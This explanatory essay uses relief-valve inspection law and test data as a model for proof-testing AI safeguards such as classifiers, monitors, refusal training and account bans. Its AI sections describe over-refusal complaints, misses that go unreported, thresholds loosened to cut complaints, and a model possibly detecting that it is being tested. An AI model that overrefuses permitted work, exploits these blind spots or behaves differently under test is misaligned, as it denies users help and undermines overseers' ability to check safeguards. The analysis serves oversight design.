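# Periodic proof-testing of safety functions: relief-valve inspection as a model for testing AI safeguards in deployment

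## What relief valves and AI safeguards have in common, and what a proof test is

A relief valve opens by itself when the pressure in a boiler, tank or pipe rises too high, and lets out enough fluid to prevent a burst. It can stay closed for years and rust or stick without anyone noticing. Engineering codes therefore require owners to examine and test relief valves on a schedule, as does the law in Britain and elsewhere. A proof test is a planned test of this kind, meant to find faults that ordinary use does not show.

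Companies that offer AI models to the public also rely on protective devices, mostly software. They screen conversations with separate programs, watch for misuse, close accounts, and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. Like relief valves, these safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. Scheduled testing works for relief valves, but three differences largely determine whether it would find failures in AI safeguards before they do harm: an AI model changes between tests, attackers search for its weak points, and it may detect that it is being tested.

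### How a relief valve works

Many plants use spring-operated relief valves. *The Effects of Maintenance Actions on the PFDavg of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valves* (Bukowski, Goble and colleagues, 2014) describes their parts. Fluid enters from below through a nozzle. A disc lies like a lid on the nozzle's top rim, which is called the seat. A spring presses the disc down while the fluid pushes it up. The set pressure is the pressure at which the valve should open. During normal operation the fluid stays at roughly 80 to 90% of the set pressure, so the spring holds the disc in place.

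If the nozzle opening has an area of one square inch and the spring presses down with a force of 100 pounds, fluid at 85 pounds per square inch (psi) pushes up with only 85 pounds and the disc stays shut. Above 100 psi, the fluid pushes harder than the spring, so the disc lifts and fluid escapes through the outlet. When the pressure has dropped far enough, the spring pushes the disc back onto the seat and the plant keeps running. The valve opens and closes without electricity or an operator.

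The National Board's *Pressure Relief Devices*, a guide for American boiler inspectors, also covers the rupture disk, a plate that bursts under excess pressure and works only once. The relief device most people have at home is the valve on a water heater, which reacts to heat as well as pressure. San Diego County's inspection checklist, *Hot Water Heater T&P Valve*, says it opens at 150 psi or at 210°F, just below the boiling point of water.

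The National Board describes the relief device as the last line of defence, which has to work when every other control has failed. Ball (2016), in *Pressure Relief Device Inspection*, adds that relief devices are not pressure controls. Thermostats, regulators and operators should keep the pressure in range, and the valve stays shut as long as they do. As a result, people learn less about the valve when the rest of the plant runs well.

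### Safe failures, dangerous failures and proof tests

A relief valve can fail by leaking, meaning it opens or lets fluid past at normal pressure. Bukowski and colleagues class this as usually a safe failure, provided the escaping fluid is not hazardous. The vessel still cannot burst, and a leak tends to be noticeable from a puddle, a hiss or lost product.

The dangerous failure is a valve that stays closed when the pressure is too high. Corrosion or adhesion between the disc and seat can hold the disc down, adding to the spring's force. In the example above, 50 pounds of sticking force would raise the opening pressure from 100 to 150 psi. Bukowski and colleagues, following industry practice, count a valve as stuck shut at that point, 1.5 times the set pressure.

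The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, makes the same distinction for automatic shutdown systems. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* calls failures safe if they could shut a process down for no reason, and dangerous if they may keep the system from acting when the process needs it. A safe failure can lead to a dangerous one. The National Board warns that constant leakage can build up scale around a valve's discharge opening until the valve no longer works properly, so a valve left leaking may eventually fail to open.

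Suppose two tanks are at 85 psi, each with a relief valve set to open at 100 psi. One valve is sound and the other is rusted solid. Both are closed and neither leaks, so a quiet year is no evidence of which one would open. Ten quiet years are no better, and arguably worse, because, as HSE points out, the probability that an undetected dangerous failure has occurred keeps rising until someone finds and repairs the fault.

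A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act. For a relief valve, that means pressure above the set pressure. (The "PFDavg" in the title of the paper by Bukowski and colleagues stands for the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the valve is in its dangerous state when excess pressure arrives.) A hidden failure is one that goes unnoticed until a demand or a test, and discovering it through a demand can be dangerous. The trade magazine Plumbing & Mechanical reported on a 20-gallon water heater in Klamath County, Oregon, whose relief valve had, in the plumbing inspector's judgement, either corroded shut or failed altogether. Pressure built up until the tank exploded and blew out the garage door, though nobody was hurt.

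On 19 January 1982, an 80-gallon water heater exploded beside the cafeteria of Star Elementary School in Spencer, Oklahoma, killing a teacher and six children. *The Shock Lingers After Oklahoma Explosion As Officials Seek* (Shalaway, 1982) reports that initial findings indicated that the relief valve's temperature probe had been missing before the explosion and that the district's maintenance staff had installed the valve improperly. A crew looking for a gas leak had serviced the heater that morning and replaced a faulty burner. Servicing a machine evidently does not test the valve that protects it. Inspectors then checked every boiler and water heater in the district, and officials shut down 36 steam boilers and 16 hot-water tanks for repair, although the district's insurers had checked its heating systems every year.

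IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, defines the third term, proof test, as a "periodic test performed to detect dangerous hidden failures", so that a repair can bring the system back to as-new condition or close to it. Green and Bell (2017) reproduce the definition in *Proof Testing*, and Bukowski and colleagues apply the same idea to relief valves. A proof test stages a demand when failure does no damage. For a relief valve, a technician puts the valve on a test stand and raises the pressure until it opens. The test limits how long a stuck valve stays in service, but does not by itself make the valve less likely to stick.

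### AI safeguards and their demands

An AI system's safeguards fall into four groups. One is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that detect likely misuse and keep the main model from responding, as Anthropic explained when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. An input classifier reads what the user sends, and an output classifier reads what the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also describes an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the request that led to it. In the paper's system, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more.

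A monitor checks for problems over a longer stretch of activity, such as many requests from one user or the actions of an AI agent, and often alerts someone else to act. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and its other most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. Account bans come last in the sequence, and Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 in the first half of 2025.

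For each safeguard one can name a demand and the two ways to fail, in parallel with the valve:

| Safety function | Demand | Safe failure | Dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Pressure above the set pressure | Leaks or opens at normal pressure | Stays shut |
| Refusal training | A harmful request reaches the model | The model declines a harmless request | The model complies |
| Input or output classifier | Harmful content in a request or reply | Blocks a harmless exchange | Lets the harmful exchange through |
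| Monitor | Misuse across many requests, or a harmful act by an AI agent | False alarm | No alarm |
| Account ban | A user who has broken the rules still has access | Shuts out an innocent user | Leaves the offender's account open |

Wrong blocks resemble leaks in practice as well as in the table's wording, because people notice both. When a classifier stops Fable 5 from answering, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. At launch, Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of the blocked requests would be harmless. Complaints arrived within days. *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), published on the Chinese technology site cnBeta, reported that security researchers found the model would not even help with reading a blog post, and that one of them, Matt Suiche, said a request to write secure code could trigger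 the safeguard. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, also noted that examples of the over-sensitive filters were already spreading online. Anthropic reported fewer false positives for a later version, Fable 5.1, than for Fable 5 at launch.

Developers also measure this kind of error in the model itself, where they call it over-refusal. Anthropic reported very low rates of it for Fable 5 in several policy areas. Banned users appealed 35,000 times in the first half of 2025, and Anthropic reversed about 1,000 bans.

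Misses produce no similar stream of complaints, because a person who wanted a harmful answer and got one has no reason to report it. The operator's own counts do not help much either. Cunningham and colleagues found that their system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The other 99.95% includes every harmless conversation that the system rightly let pass and every harmful one that it missed, and the count does not separate them.

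A wrong block, like a leak, is not entirely "safe". A programmer who cannot get good help with secure code may ship insecure code. Wrong blocks may also lead to weaker protection, as scale does on a leaking valve. A classifier typically scores each exchange and blocks those above a threshold. The quickest way to reduce complaints about wrong blocks is to raise the threshold, but unless the classifier itself improves, this lets more harmful exchanges through.

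It is easier to tell when a relief valve is needed than when an AI safeguard is. A pressure gauge shows whether the pressure went above 100 psi, but reviewers have to judge whether a request for a security audit is a demand on the safeguard or ordinary work, and they can disagree. An AI safeguard also seldom fails as completely as a rusted valve. It may still block most harmful requests but miss one kind, so an operator has to decide what miss rate counts as a failure before any test can find one.

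### Whether frequent demands make proof tests unnecessary

A classifier on a service with millions of users meets demands every day, whereas a relief valve in a well-run plant may never meet one. The classifier still needs a proof test, because daily traffic may not reveal its failures. Constant use can largely replace a proof test for car brakes, because the driver feels it when they go soft.

Green and Bell explain that under engineering standards, engineers use the average probability of failure on demand for a safety function with few demands, and normally use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour where demands are frequent. This distinction makes sense if a fault soon meets a demand and causes a visible accident. But a request that an AI safeguard misses may have no visible result. Defining a hidden failure as one that stays invisible until a demand or a test is therefore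 too optimistic for AI safeguards, whose failures can stay invisible through thousands of demands.

Frequent demands can stand in for proof tests only where someone notices the misses. Suppose a safeguard has stopped working for one kind of request, *d* such requests arrive each day, and the operator notices each miss independently with probability *q*. The operator will then take an average of 1/(*d* × *q*) days to learn of the failure. With 20 such requests a day, that is a little over an hour if the operator notices every miss, but 500 days if the operator notices one in 10,000.

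Operators have ways to raise *q*. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two, the company's own detection systems and reports from users. User reports work best when a miss has a victim who can complain, which is more likely with harassment than with a question about pathogens. Operators can also track the number of blocks, a signal that relief valves don't provide. If a classifier that normally stops 500 exchanges in a million suddenly stops none, anyone watching the figure will see that something has broken. But if the classifier stops working for only one language or one narrow topic, the total may hardly change, and it also varies with what users ask.

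Evidence that an AI safeguard missed something can also disappear. A technician who tests a relief valve three years after it sticks will still find the fault. But Anthropic deletes the traffic it retains from its most capable models after 30 days in almost all cases, so an investigator who first suspects a miss in the third month will usually have no conversation left to examine.

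## The legal duty to examine relief valves

Testing a relief valve often means shutting down the equipment it protects, so the owner loses production even if the valve turns out to be sound. An owner who is free to choose may well postpone the test. Legislators took that choice away after a long run of boiler explosions. Britain's Factory and Workshop Act 1901 required every factory steam boiler to have a safety valve and required a competent person to examine the boiler at least once every fourteen months.

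In 1905 a boiler explosion at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Two years later the state created a board to write boiler rules. Other states wrote different rules, so a manufacturer could not count on selling the same boiler in two states. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) drew up a common code, and its first edition is dated 1914. In 1919 chief inspectors from states and cities founded the National Board to get the code applied uniformly.

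### Construction codes, in-service codes and law

Three kinds of document govern a relief valve, and people often confuse them. Construction codes cover how a manufacturer designs, makes and certifies the valve. In-service codes cover how the owner inspects, tests and repairs it. Laws require the owner to do this work.

ASME's Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code is mainly a construction code. According to Inspectioneering, a trade site for plant inspectors, its Section VIII, on pressure vessels, covers design, fabrication, testing, inspection and certification. Section XIII, added in 2021, covers overpressure protection. A manufacturer that meets the code may put ASME's mark on the valve, and Ball tells inspectors to check that the letters beside the mark fit the use, such as HV for a heating boiler. ISO 4126, the international standard for overpressure protection devices, has a similar role.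 Its first part covers the safety valve as a product, but not how a plant uses it.

An ASME mark is therefore evidence about the valve on the day it left the factory. After that, American owners mostly use codes from two other bodies.

One is the American Petroleum Institute (API), whose code API 510 covers vessels in service at refineries and chemical plants and the relief devices that protect them. The eleventh edition describes ASME's code as "written for new construction" and gives API 510 precedence where the two conflict over a vessel already in use. A companion document, API 576, describes how to inspect and repair relief devices at the owner's plant. It excludes devices that need outside power or a person to operate them. API (2024) does not intend its recommendations to override regulators' requirements.

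The National Board publishes the other main in-service code. *National Board Inspection Code (NBIC), 2025 Edition* (2025) covers what happens after construction, in four parts: installation, inspection, repairs and alterations, and relief devices.

These codes become binding only when a law or regulator adopts them. In August 2025, for example, the American pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, amended its rules to incorporate 19 updated industry standards. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2025) lists a 2017 version of API 510 among them, although API had already published a newer edition. A law that adopts a private code usually adopts one dated version, and engineers may revise the code several times before the law is updated.

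According to the National Board's *NBIC Pressure Relief Device (PRD) Inspection Guide*, virtually all jurisdictions in North America require by law that relief devices be made and certified under the ASME construction code. The duty to test valves in service varies more from place to place, and Britain's is one of the clearest.

### Britain's Regulations, step by step

*The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000* apply to pressure systems at work in Great Britain. They cover steam at any pressure and gases at more than 0.5 bar (about 7 psi) above atmospheric pressure. Some systems are exempt, including weapons and certain research apparatus. Small systems without steam are exempt from the examination duties if the pressure in bar multiplied by the volume in litres is less than 250 for each vessel. For example, an air compressor at 10 bar is exempt from these duties if it has a 24-litre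 tank (240) but not if it has a 50-litre tank (500).

Before a laundry can run a steam boiler, it must establish the boiler's safe operating limits and have a written scheme of examination (regulation 8). The scheme lists the parts that need periodic examination and specifies what the examination involves and how often it takes place. Vessels and pipework are listed only if a defect in them could cause danger. Protective devices, including bursting discs and devices that only give a warning, must all be listed, on the assumption that the failure of any of them matters.

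A competent person, the qualified examiner whom the Regulations require, must draw up the scheme or certify it as suitable. Where appropriate, the scheme must provide for an examination before the boiler's first use, which can catch a valve that is defective from the start. The 1901 Act fixed the number of months between examinations, but the Regulations leave the frequency to the scheme. A competent person must review the scheme from time to time to see whether it still suits the way the laundry uses the boiler. For instance, if the laundry moves to a water supply that leaves more scale, examinations may need to be more frequent.

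In law, an "examination" is wider and looser than a proof test. It is a "careful and critical scrutiny", with testing "where appropriate", so the examiner decides whether to test. For a relief valve that decision should be easy, since nobody can tell from the outside whether the disc has rusted to its seat. The examiner also has to judge whether the system will remain safe until the next examination, given normal maintenance. This forecast is reasonable for a valve because corrosion is gradual and the same valve stays in place. An examiner could not make the same forecast for an AI safeguard if the developer might replace the model the following week.

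The competent person can be a company acting through its employees, but not an individual employee, so a large chemical firm may examine its own valves. HSE's *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 (PSSR)*, the regulator's summary of the law, adds that in-house examiners should be independent of the people who operate the plant and must have enough authority to stop the equipment.

If the examiner finishes on 1 March, regulation 9 requires the written report to reach the laundry within 28 days, by 29 March, or sooner if the examiner has set an earlier deadline for a repair. The report gives the condition of each part examined, any repairs needed to prevent danger or keep the protective devices working, and the date by which the laundry must complete them. It also gives the examiner's opinion on whether the scheme is still suitable, and a date after which the boiler may not run without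 a new examination.

If either deadline passes before the work is done, the laundry must stop using the boiler because its permission to do so has expired. This applies even if nobody has shown that the boiler has become dangerous and no official has issued an order.

The laundry can postpone the examination only once. The examiner who wrote the report must agree in writing, the delay must not give rise to danger, and the laundry must notify the enforcing authority before the original date.

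Regulation 10 applies if the examiner believes that the boiler will cause imminent danger unless it is repaired. The examiner must immediately report this to the laundry in writing, and the laundry must keep the boiler off until the repair is complete. The examiner must also send the same details to the enforcing authority within 14 days of completing the examination, here by 15 March, so the authority learns of the danger even if the laundry does not want it to.

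Ordinary reports go only to the laundry, which must keep the latest one and any older ones that would help in assessing the boiler's safety. The examiner has no duty to tell the authority about a defective valve unless it poses imminent danger. The Regulations therefore protect individual sites but do not produce a national count of how many valves fail.

Between examinations, regulation 13 requires anyone whose employees modify or repair a pressure system to ensure that the work does not impair a protective device. Regulation 6 imposes the same duty for installation, and the apparently faulty valve installation at the school in Spencer shows why it is needed. For AI safeguards, the counterpart of a repair is a model update, which happens far more often.

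### The American route

The United States has no single counterpart to the British Regulations. The process safety rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal regulator, covers plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. It requires the employer to keep information on the plant's equipment, including the relief system's design and the basis for it. Paragraph (j) of the rule, on "mechanical integrity", requires testing.

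The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-67-037* is the state's version of this paragraph. It covers equipment including vessels, piping, relief and vent systems, emergency shutdown systems, alarms and pumps. Employers must write maintenance procedures, train the staff who carry them out, and inspect and test the equipment.

The federal rule does not specify how many years may pass between tests either. As OSHA explained in a 2016 memorandum, the tests must follow "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and their frequency must follow those practices and the manufacturer's recommendations. Employers must test more often where their own experience shows the need. An inspector deciding what counts as good practice for a relief valve will naturally look at API 510 or the National Board's code, so a voluntary code can become the standard for a legal duty without appearing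 in the text of the law. Engineers can update the code without waiting for a legislature, but an employer and a regulator may disagree about what it requires.

The employer must record the date and result of each test and who performed it. A bad result has milder consequences than in Britain. According to Ecesis, which sells compliance software, the employer must either correct deficiencies before continued use or document interim measures. A plant with a defective valve may therefore keep running if the employer has temporarily made it safe in another way.

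Failing to test safety equipment can itself lead to a penalty. The Fifth Circuit (2020), a federal appeals court, heard a case about a Sanderson plant that used more than 10,000 pounds of ammonia. OSHA had charged the company with lacking written procedures for its safety cutouts, which shut equipment down automatically, and with failing to inspect and test equipment that included three compressor cutouts. Like relief valves, cutouts are safety functions that stay idle until something goes wrong.

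Boilers mostly fall under state law, which typically requires a current inspection certificate. The National Board's *Recommended Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Legislation* (2005) is a model statute for states. Under the National Board's guide for inspectors, if the owner has no record of a test, the inspector asks the owner to lift the valve's test lever, provided it has one and the contents are safe to release. If the valve does not move, the equipment must leave service immediately and stay out until the valve is repaired or replaced.

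### How often owners must test

Neither British law nor OSHA's rule fixes an interval, so the numbers come from the codes. The National Board's code distinguishes two tests. In a lever test, someone lifts the valve by hand to show that it can move. In a set-pressure test, a technician raises the pressure to find the point at which the valve opens by itself. A committee agenda from the National Board (2023) reproduces the intervals in the code's 2021 edition, which appear here beside the limits in API 510.

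| Equipment | Lever test | Set-pressure test |
|---|---|---|
| Water heaters | Every two months | None listed |
| Low-pressure steam and hot-water heating boilers | Every three months | Yearly, before the heating season |
| Power boilers below 400 psi | Every six months | Yearly, or before a planned shutdown |
| Power boilers at 400 psi or more | None listed | Every three years, or before a planned shutdown |
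| Vessels and pipes with steam | None listed | Yearly |
| Vessels and pipes with air or clean, dry gas | None listed | Every three years |
| Vessels and pipes with propane or refrigerant | None listed | Every five years |
| Valves combined with a rupture disk | None listed | Every five years |
| Typical process plant (API 510) | None listed | At most every five years |
| Clean, noncorrosive process service (API 510) | None listed | At most every ten years |

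The boilers with the highest pressure need the fewest tests. The National Board explains that staff attend high-pressure boilers continuously, while many low-pressure boilers run automatically with nobody watching. An attendant who sees the pressure climbing can shut off the burner before the valve has to act. In an unattended basement, the valve may be the only remaining protection, so the owner needs more recent evidence that it works.

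The table doesn't explain its intervals for vessels and pipes, but they probably depend on how the fluid affects the valve. Steam is hot and wet, so it can corrode the disc and seat and leave scale on them. Clean, dry gas leaves little residue, as do propane and refrigerants in a closed system. A rupture disk underneath a valve can keep corrosive or clogging fluid from reaching it. API 510 similarly allows ten years between inspections for clean service and five for ordinary process fluids, which may foul the valve.

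The two codes use test intervals differently. The National Board suggests intervals for owners who have no test records or inspection history, and wants owners to shorten them when results are poor. For heaters that use a hot fluid such as oil, the code's committees approved a starting interval of a year or less, which a good record can extend to three years at most. API 510 instead sets outer limits, which an owner may exceed only with documented experience or a formal risk assessment. When a test finds a valve stuck or badly fouled, the interval must be shortened unless a review shows that the valve will be reliable without the change. *Pressure Relief Valve Inspection, Testing and Maintenance Intervals* (2016), a conference paper, describes choosing an interval as still a major challenge for plants under OSHA's rule, because ten years is only a maximum.

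API 510 also uses the same two numbers for inspections of the vessel itself. *Pressure Vessel Inspection Frequencies*, an extract by the consultancy SAFTENG, shows that the code normally requires an external inspection at least every five years and an internal or equivalent one at least every ten, or sooner if the wall is wearing thin. A vessel can pass both inspections even if its relief valve is stuck.

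Owners do ask for more time. A request on the 2023 agenda of the National Board's committee sought rules for deferring a test when a plant cannot release the valve or has extended the period between its shutdowns. The committee approved a proposal that January, but it went back for revision after colleagues on the inspection side raised comments. According to the request, owners usually analyse the risk before they defer. But an owner who wants the delay has a reason to find the risk small, which is presumably why British law requires the examiner's agreement and a notice to the authority.

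### Five features that make the duty work

British and American law differ in form, but five features do most of the work in both.

| Feature | Britain's 2000 Regulations | OSHA's process safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of devices | The written scheme covers every protective device | Relief systems are among the equipment covered |
| A stated frequency | The scheme sets it | Manufacturers' advice and good engineering practice set it |
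| A qualified examiner | A competent person | Trained staff, with further qualifications under the codes |
| A dated report | Due within 28 days | A record of each test |
| Loss of permission to operate | Automatic once a deadline passes | Repair before further use, or interim measures |

The list comes first because a valve missing from it never falls due for a test. A plant could then have a spotless inspection record while an unlisted valve rusts. An AI developer would be in the same position if it tested its classifiers every month but forgot one that screens a rarely used product.

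A stated test frequency is necessary because a valve's failure can stay hidden, so nobody has a reason to test it today rather than next year. The dated report makes that frequency enforceable, because an inspector who knows nothing about the plant can compare two dates and see that a test is overdue without judging the state of the valve.

A qualified examiner is harder to guarantee by law. A statute can require the examiner to be competent and somewhat independent of the people who run the plant, but it cannot ensure that the examination is thorough, as the insurers' yearly checks in Spencer suggest.

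Under the British rule, an owner who misses the examination deadline may not operate until the examination takes place. Each day of delay loses a day's production, so the owner has a commercial reason to book the examiner early. Without that rule, an owner who skips a test saves a day's production and will probably not have an accident as a result, because most valves are sound in most years. An AI developer could voluntarily adopt a list, a frequency, an examiner and a dated report, but it would find a promise to suspend its own product over an overdue test much harder to keep without a regulator to enforce it.

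## How a relief valve is tested and what the records show

British law leaves the examiner to decide how to test a relief valve, and American employers have to follow good engineering practice. The Savannah River Site, a US Department of Energy nuclear complex in South Carolina, has published an unusually full account of its method and results. It has about 3,500 relief valves. According to *Validation of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Time to Failure*, the site's own repair shop, certified to the National Board's code, handles roughly 1,200 valves a year. *Statistical Performance Evaluation of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Reliability Improvements* (Watson, Gross and Harris, 2015) reports more than 11,000 tests of new and used valves in ten years.

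### From the plant to the test stand

Maintenance staff first release the pressure from the equipment and remove the valve. Some facilities at the site own two identical valves for each position, so staff can replace the old valve immediately with a freshly tested one, with little downtime.

In the shop, a mechanic checks the outside of the valve for damage, corrosion and deposits, and notes the manufacturer, model and any serial number. The mechanic then puts the valve on a test stand as it arrived, without cleaning it, and raises the inlet pressure until the disc pops open. The mechanic records that pressure as the first lift and, if the valve allows it, repeats the test three times and records those lifts too.

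The key test result is R, the first-lift pressure divided by the set pressure. For a valve that should open at 100 psi, a first lift at 104 psi gives an R of 1.04. A used valve with an R above 1.1 must be taken apart, cleaned and repaired. At 1.3 it has failed its proof test, and at 1.5 it counts as stuck shut. These thresholds are conventions. A valve with an R of 1.5 did open on the test stand, but the plant's pipes and vessels might not have withstood the pressure it needed to open.

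To repair a valve, the mechanic takes it apart, cleans the parts, replaces worn ones and smooths the seat so that it seals. The mechanic then reassembles the valve and resets it to its original set pressure. It has to pass a second test before it returns to the plant. New valves get the same test, at most six months before installation.

Since late 2003 the site has also carried out a root-cause analysis of every valve it finds stuck shut. Engineers look for the cause, record it, and recommend how to prevent a repeat. *Results of Root Cause Analyses of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Failures* (Bukowski and Gross, 2010) draws on 44 such analyses from more than 5,600 tests. The test stand can show that a valve needed too much pressure to open, but not whether the owner should buy a different model, cover the valve or test it sooner.

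### Why only the first lift counts

In July 2004 the shop tested a valve from a cooling-water system with a set pressure of 90 psi. It first opened at 145 psi, a ratio to set pressure (R) of 1.61, so it was stuck shut. The next three lifts came at 92, 93 and 93 psi. The valve would have seemed sound from those three lifts alone, and the average of all four gives a passing R of 1.18.

*Extending Pressure Relief Valve Inspection Intervals by Using Statistical Analysis* (Gross and Harris, 2006) describes the search for the cause. The mechanics found no visible damage and no corrosion on the sliding parts. The disc showed no sign of metal-to-metal bonding under an electron microscope. X-ray analysis found oxygen-rich deposits on the disc and the seat, and Gross and Harris concluded that these deposits had held the two surfaces together. The first lift broke that bond, leaving only the spring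 to hold the disc down.

A relief valve has to be tested as found, before any cleaning, adjustment or repair, because that is the condition it would have been in during a pressure surge in the plant. The shop can measure this condition only on the first lift, since lifting the valve is itself a kind of repair.

SAFTENG's *API 570 now officially mandates “As-Received” Bench Testing* explains that some repair shops used to clean valves before testing them, which hid failures and corrupted the records that owners used to justify their test intervals. The 2024 edition of API 570, which covers piping in service, now requires the shop to record the valve's condition on arrival and to do a first pop test before any cleaning. If the valve fails, the shop must take it apart to find the cause, and the owner must reconsider the interval. API said the edition strengthens requirements for relief devices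 in general. Some operators have similar rules. The Australian power company Snowy Hydro's standard, *Pressure Relief Valve Bench Testing* (2023), requires results from both before and after any cleaning or adjustment, and an investigation if the valve opens above 110% of its set pressure.

An AI developer who retrains a classifier before measuring what it was missing loses the same kind of evidence.

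### What a lever check shows

If the disc moves in a lever test, the valve is not stuck now, but it may have been before the test. The test does not measure the pressure at which the valve would have opened. The lever multiplies the force of the hand, so a person can probably break a bond that would have held against 1.5 times the set pressure. If somebody had pulled a lever on the cooling-water valve, the disc would most likely have moved, and the record would have shown a pass.

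The lever is still useful for maintenance. Watson and colleagues report that corroding spring washers can eventually grip the stem of a valve that nobody exercises, so regular lifting may keep a valve from seizing. This is a good reason for the frequent lever tests that the National Board suggests. But a long series of passed lever tests is weak evidence of how the valve would have behaved without them.

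Technicians can work out the pressure at which a valve would open without removing it. Emerson, which sells such equipment, describes a device that pulls on the valve's stem with a measured force while the system runs at reduced pressure. The valve in the opening example has a nozzle of one square inch and a spring that presses with 100 pounds. At 60 psi the fluid pushes up with 60 pounds, so a sound valve needs another 40 pounds to open. If the device has to pull with 90 pounds, about 50 pounds of sticking force is holding the disc, and the valve would have opened on its own at 150 psi. Snowy Hydro generally rules out testing air valves in place, because technicians would probably be unable to measure the pressure at which the valves close again.

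Pulling the lever before a test can also hide a stuck valve. Workers often pull it before unbolting the valve to make sure the pressure is gone, whatever the gauge reads. The first lift in the shop is then really the second, and a valve that had been stuck for years may open at its set pressure.

To find out how much this had distorted their data, Gross and Harris temporarily excluded 184 valves whose first lift was within 1% of the average of the later ones, since a valve that somebody had already operated would look like that. Their statistical conclusions did not change. But a valve that never stuck looks the same, so this check could not identify the stuck valves that somebody had freed with a lever. The site's counts of stuck valves are therefore more likely too low than too high.

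### New valves that are already stuck

Bukowski, Gross and Goble (2013), in *Investigation of Adhesion Formation*, examined tests of 1,000 new valves with stainless steel seats and discs. They counted a valve as showing adhesion if the pressure at its first lift was at least 1 psi above the average of the next three, with a wider margin for valves set above 500 psi. By that measure, 462 of the valves had begun to stick while in storage. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, including cold welding, but have not settled on an explanation or found a way to prevent it.

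Most of this adhesion was harmless. Eight valves failed the test, and four of those were stuck shut. All eight had an opening no wider than one inch and a set pressure below 150 psi, so a small adhesive force could raise their opening pressure by a large percentage. If adhesion adds 5 pounds of force on an opening of 0.2 square inches, the fluid needs an extra 25 psi to lift the disc. A valve set at 50 psi then opens at 75 psi and counts as stuck shut, while a valve set at 500 psi opens at 525 psi and passes.

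An initial failure is a device that has already failed when it enters service. Four of the study's 509 small, low-pressure valves were stuck shut (0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 2%). A fifth valve among the 1,000 failed to open because of a manufacturing defect. An owner who doesn't test new valves would have no protection from such a valve until the first scheduled test, perhaps years later.

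All eight failed valves came from one manufacturer, which had also supplied almost half of the small, low-pressure valves. Even so, the difference between suppliers was larger than chance would readily explain. The paper does not attribute the failures to the company itself, because the cause might be a design feature that other manufacturers might also use.

A follow-up study, *Effects of Seat Width on Development of Adhesions* (Bukowski, Gross and colleagues, 2015), found that all the failures had occurred in valves with seats wider than 0.03 inches. Of these 251 valves, 4 (1.6%) were stuck shut, compared with none of the 230 with narrower seats. A wider seat gives the metal surfaces more area over which to stick.

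The 1.6% estimate may be too high. It rose from 0.4% of all 1,000 valves to 0.8% and then 1.6% as the researchers narrowed the group, but the same four failures were counted each time. The researchers chose the groups after seeing which valves had failed, which tends to exaggerate the failure rate within them. The absence of stuck valves among the 230 with narrow seats doesn't prove much either. If 1% of such valves really were stuck, a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in ten. The physical explanation is plausible, but confirming the rate would require data from other valves.

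A more troubling possibility in the same paper is that valves may stick again after installation. Testing a new valve breaks the adhesion, but the valve then sits closed in the plant, just as it did in storage. Nobody knows how quickly the surfaces might stick again. If it takes years, a test before installation gives years of protection. If it takes days or weeks, about 1.6% of the vulnerable valves would be stuck for nearly all of their time in service, however recently they had passed a test. These valves would set a minimum average probability of failure on demand that more frequent testing could hardly lower.

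### What years in service do to a valve

Gross and Harris wanted to know whether valves open at higher pressures the longer they are in service. They collected more than 500 test records of used valves from the three years to April 2005. After they excluded doubtful records, including those from facilities that routinely swapped valves, 319 remained. Most of the valves were in good order. The median R was 1.01, and nine in ten valves had an R below 1.09. On average, R rose by 0.0006 a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

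They then ran more than 100 further analyses on subsets of the data. In the 56 valves that handled liquids, the opening pressure rose by about 2% of the set pressure a year. The steepest rise, 2.3% a year, was in 32 small liquid valves with soft seats, made of a rubber-like material. A hundred comparisons would produce about one result that strong by chance, but rubber hardens with age, so the finding may well be real.

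The flat overall trend offers limited reassurance, because the average can stay flat while a few valves rust shut, and those few are the ones that matter. The analysis also excluded four valves that opened above 1.5 times their set pressure for causes that investigators had identified. These included rust, deposits and insect nests, all of which take time to build up. In the fuller data, which included leaking and damaged valves, 1.9% of valves were stuck shut.

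Individual cases suggest that time does matter for some valves. One valve stayed in a chilled-water system for ten years because someone had overlooked its five-year test, and the mechanics found heavy corrosion and a broken spring. A steam valve passed its tests after two and four years, then leaked at the test after six.

In a 2014 paper, Bukowski and colleagues focused on a group that was especially likely to fail: used valves with stainless seats and discs, small openings, low set pressures and at least one part of ordinary carbon steel. The valve was stuck shut in 13 of 195 tests, or nearly 7%. They reviewed the root-cause analysis of each failure and judged whether the user could reasonably have prevented it.

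| Cause | Stuck-shut results | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adhesion between seat and disc | 2 | Chance |
| Wrong spring, in the same valve both times | 2 | Chance |
| Corrosion where two different metals touched | 2 | Chance |
| A design with carbon steel parts that corroded | 2 | User |
| No protection from the weather | 1 | User |
| Left in service 11 to 15 months too long | 4 | User |

By this count, the user was responsible for seven of the 13. The two with the unsuitable design are the clearest cases. The site had wanted valves made entirely of stainless steel, but in 2005 it found one stuck with two carbon steel parts inside, one of which the manufacturer had included intentionally. The site asked for an all-stainless version and did not get one. It withdrew the model only in 2008, after a second one had stuck.

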